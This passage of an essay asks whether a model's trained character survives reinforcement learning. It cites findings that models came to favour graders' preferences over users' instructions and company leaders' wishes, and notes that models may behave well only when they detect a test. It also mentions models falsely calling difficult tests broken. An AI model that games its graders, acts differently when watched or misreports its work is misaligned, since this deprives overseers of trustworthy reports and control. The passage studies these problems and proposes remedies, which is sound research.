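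The trained character may not survive reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models' sycophancy barely changed when the reward was neutral about it, so honesty about the limits of an answer might also survive wherever the reward ignores it. But Apollo Research reports that, in its joint work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured graders' preferences over both users' instructions and the stated wishes of the company's leaders as reinforcement learning went on. A trained character is therefore most likely to weaken where the reward conflicts with it, which is also where it is most needed.

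People keep their professional standards partly because they learned them from sources other than their employer. A doctor learned hers at medical school and from colleagues, so her employer can change her pay without changing what she learned. But a model's principles are stored in the same weights that every later update adjusts, so further training can change them. Developers can't easily test whether the principles have survived, since a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

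Two changes might help. A developer could train the model's character after training it on verifiable rewards, since Yin and colleagues kept most of the gains from both kinds of training when they trained on mathematics before chat. To encourage honesty, it could also give the model the same reward for correctly reporting that a test is broken as for passing the test. People would have to verify a good sample of those reports, or the model would soon learn to call every difficult test broken.
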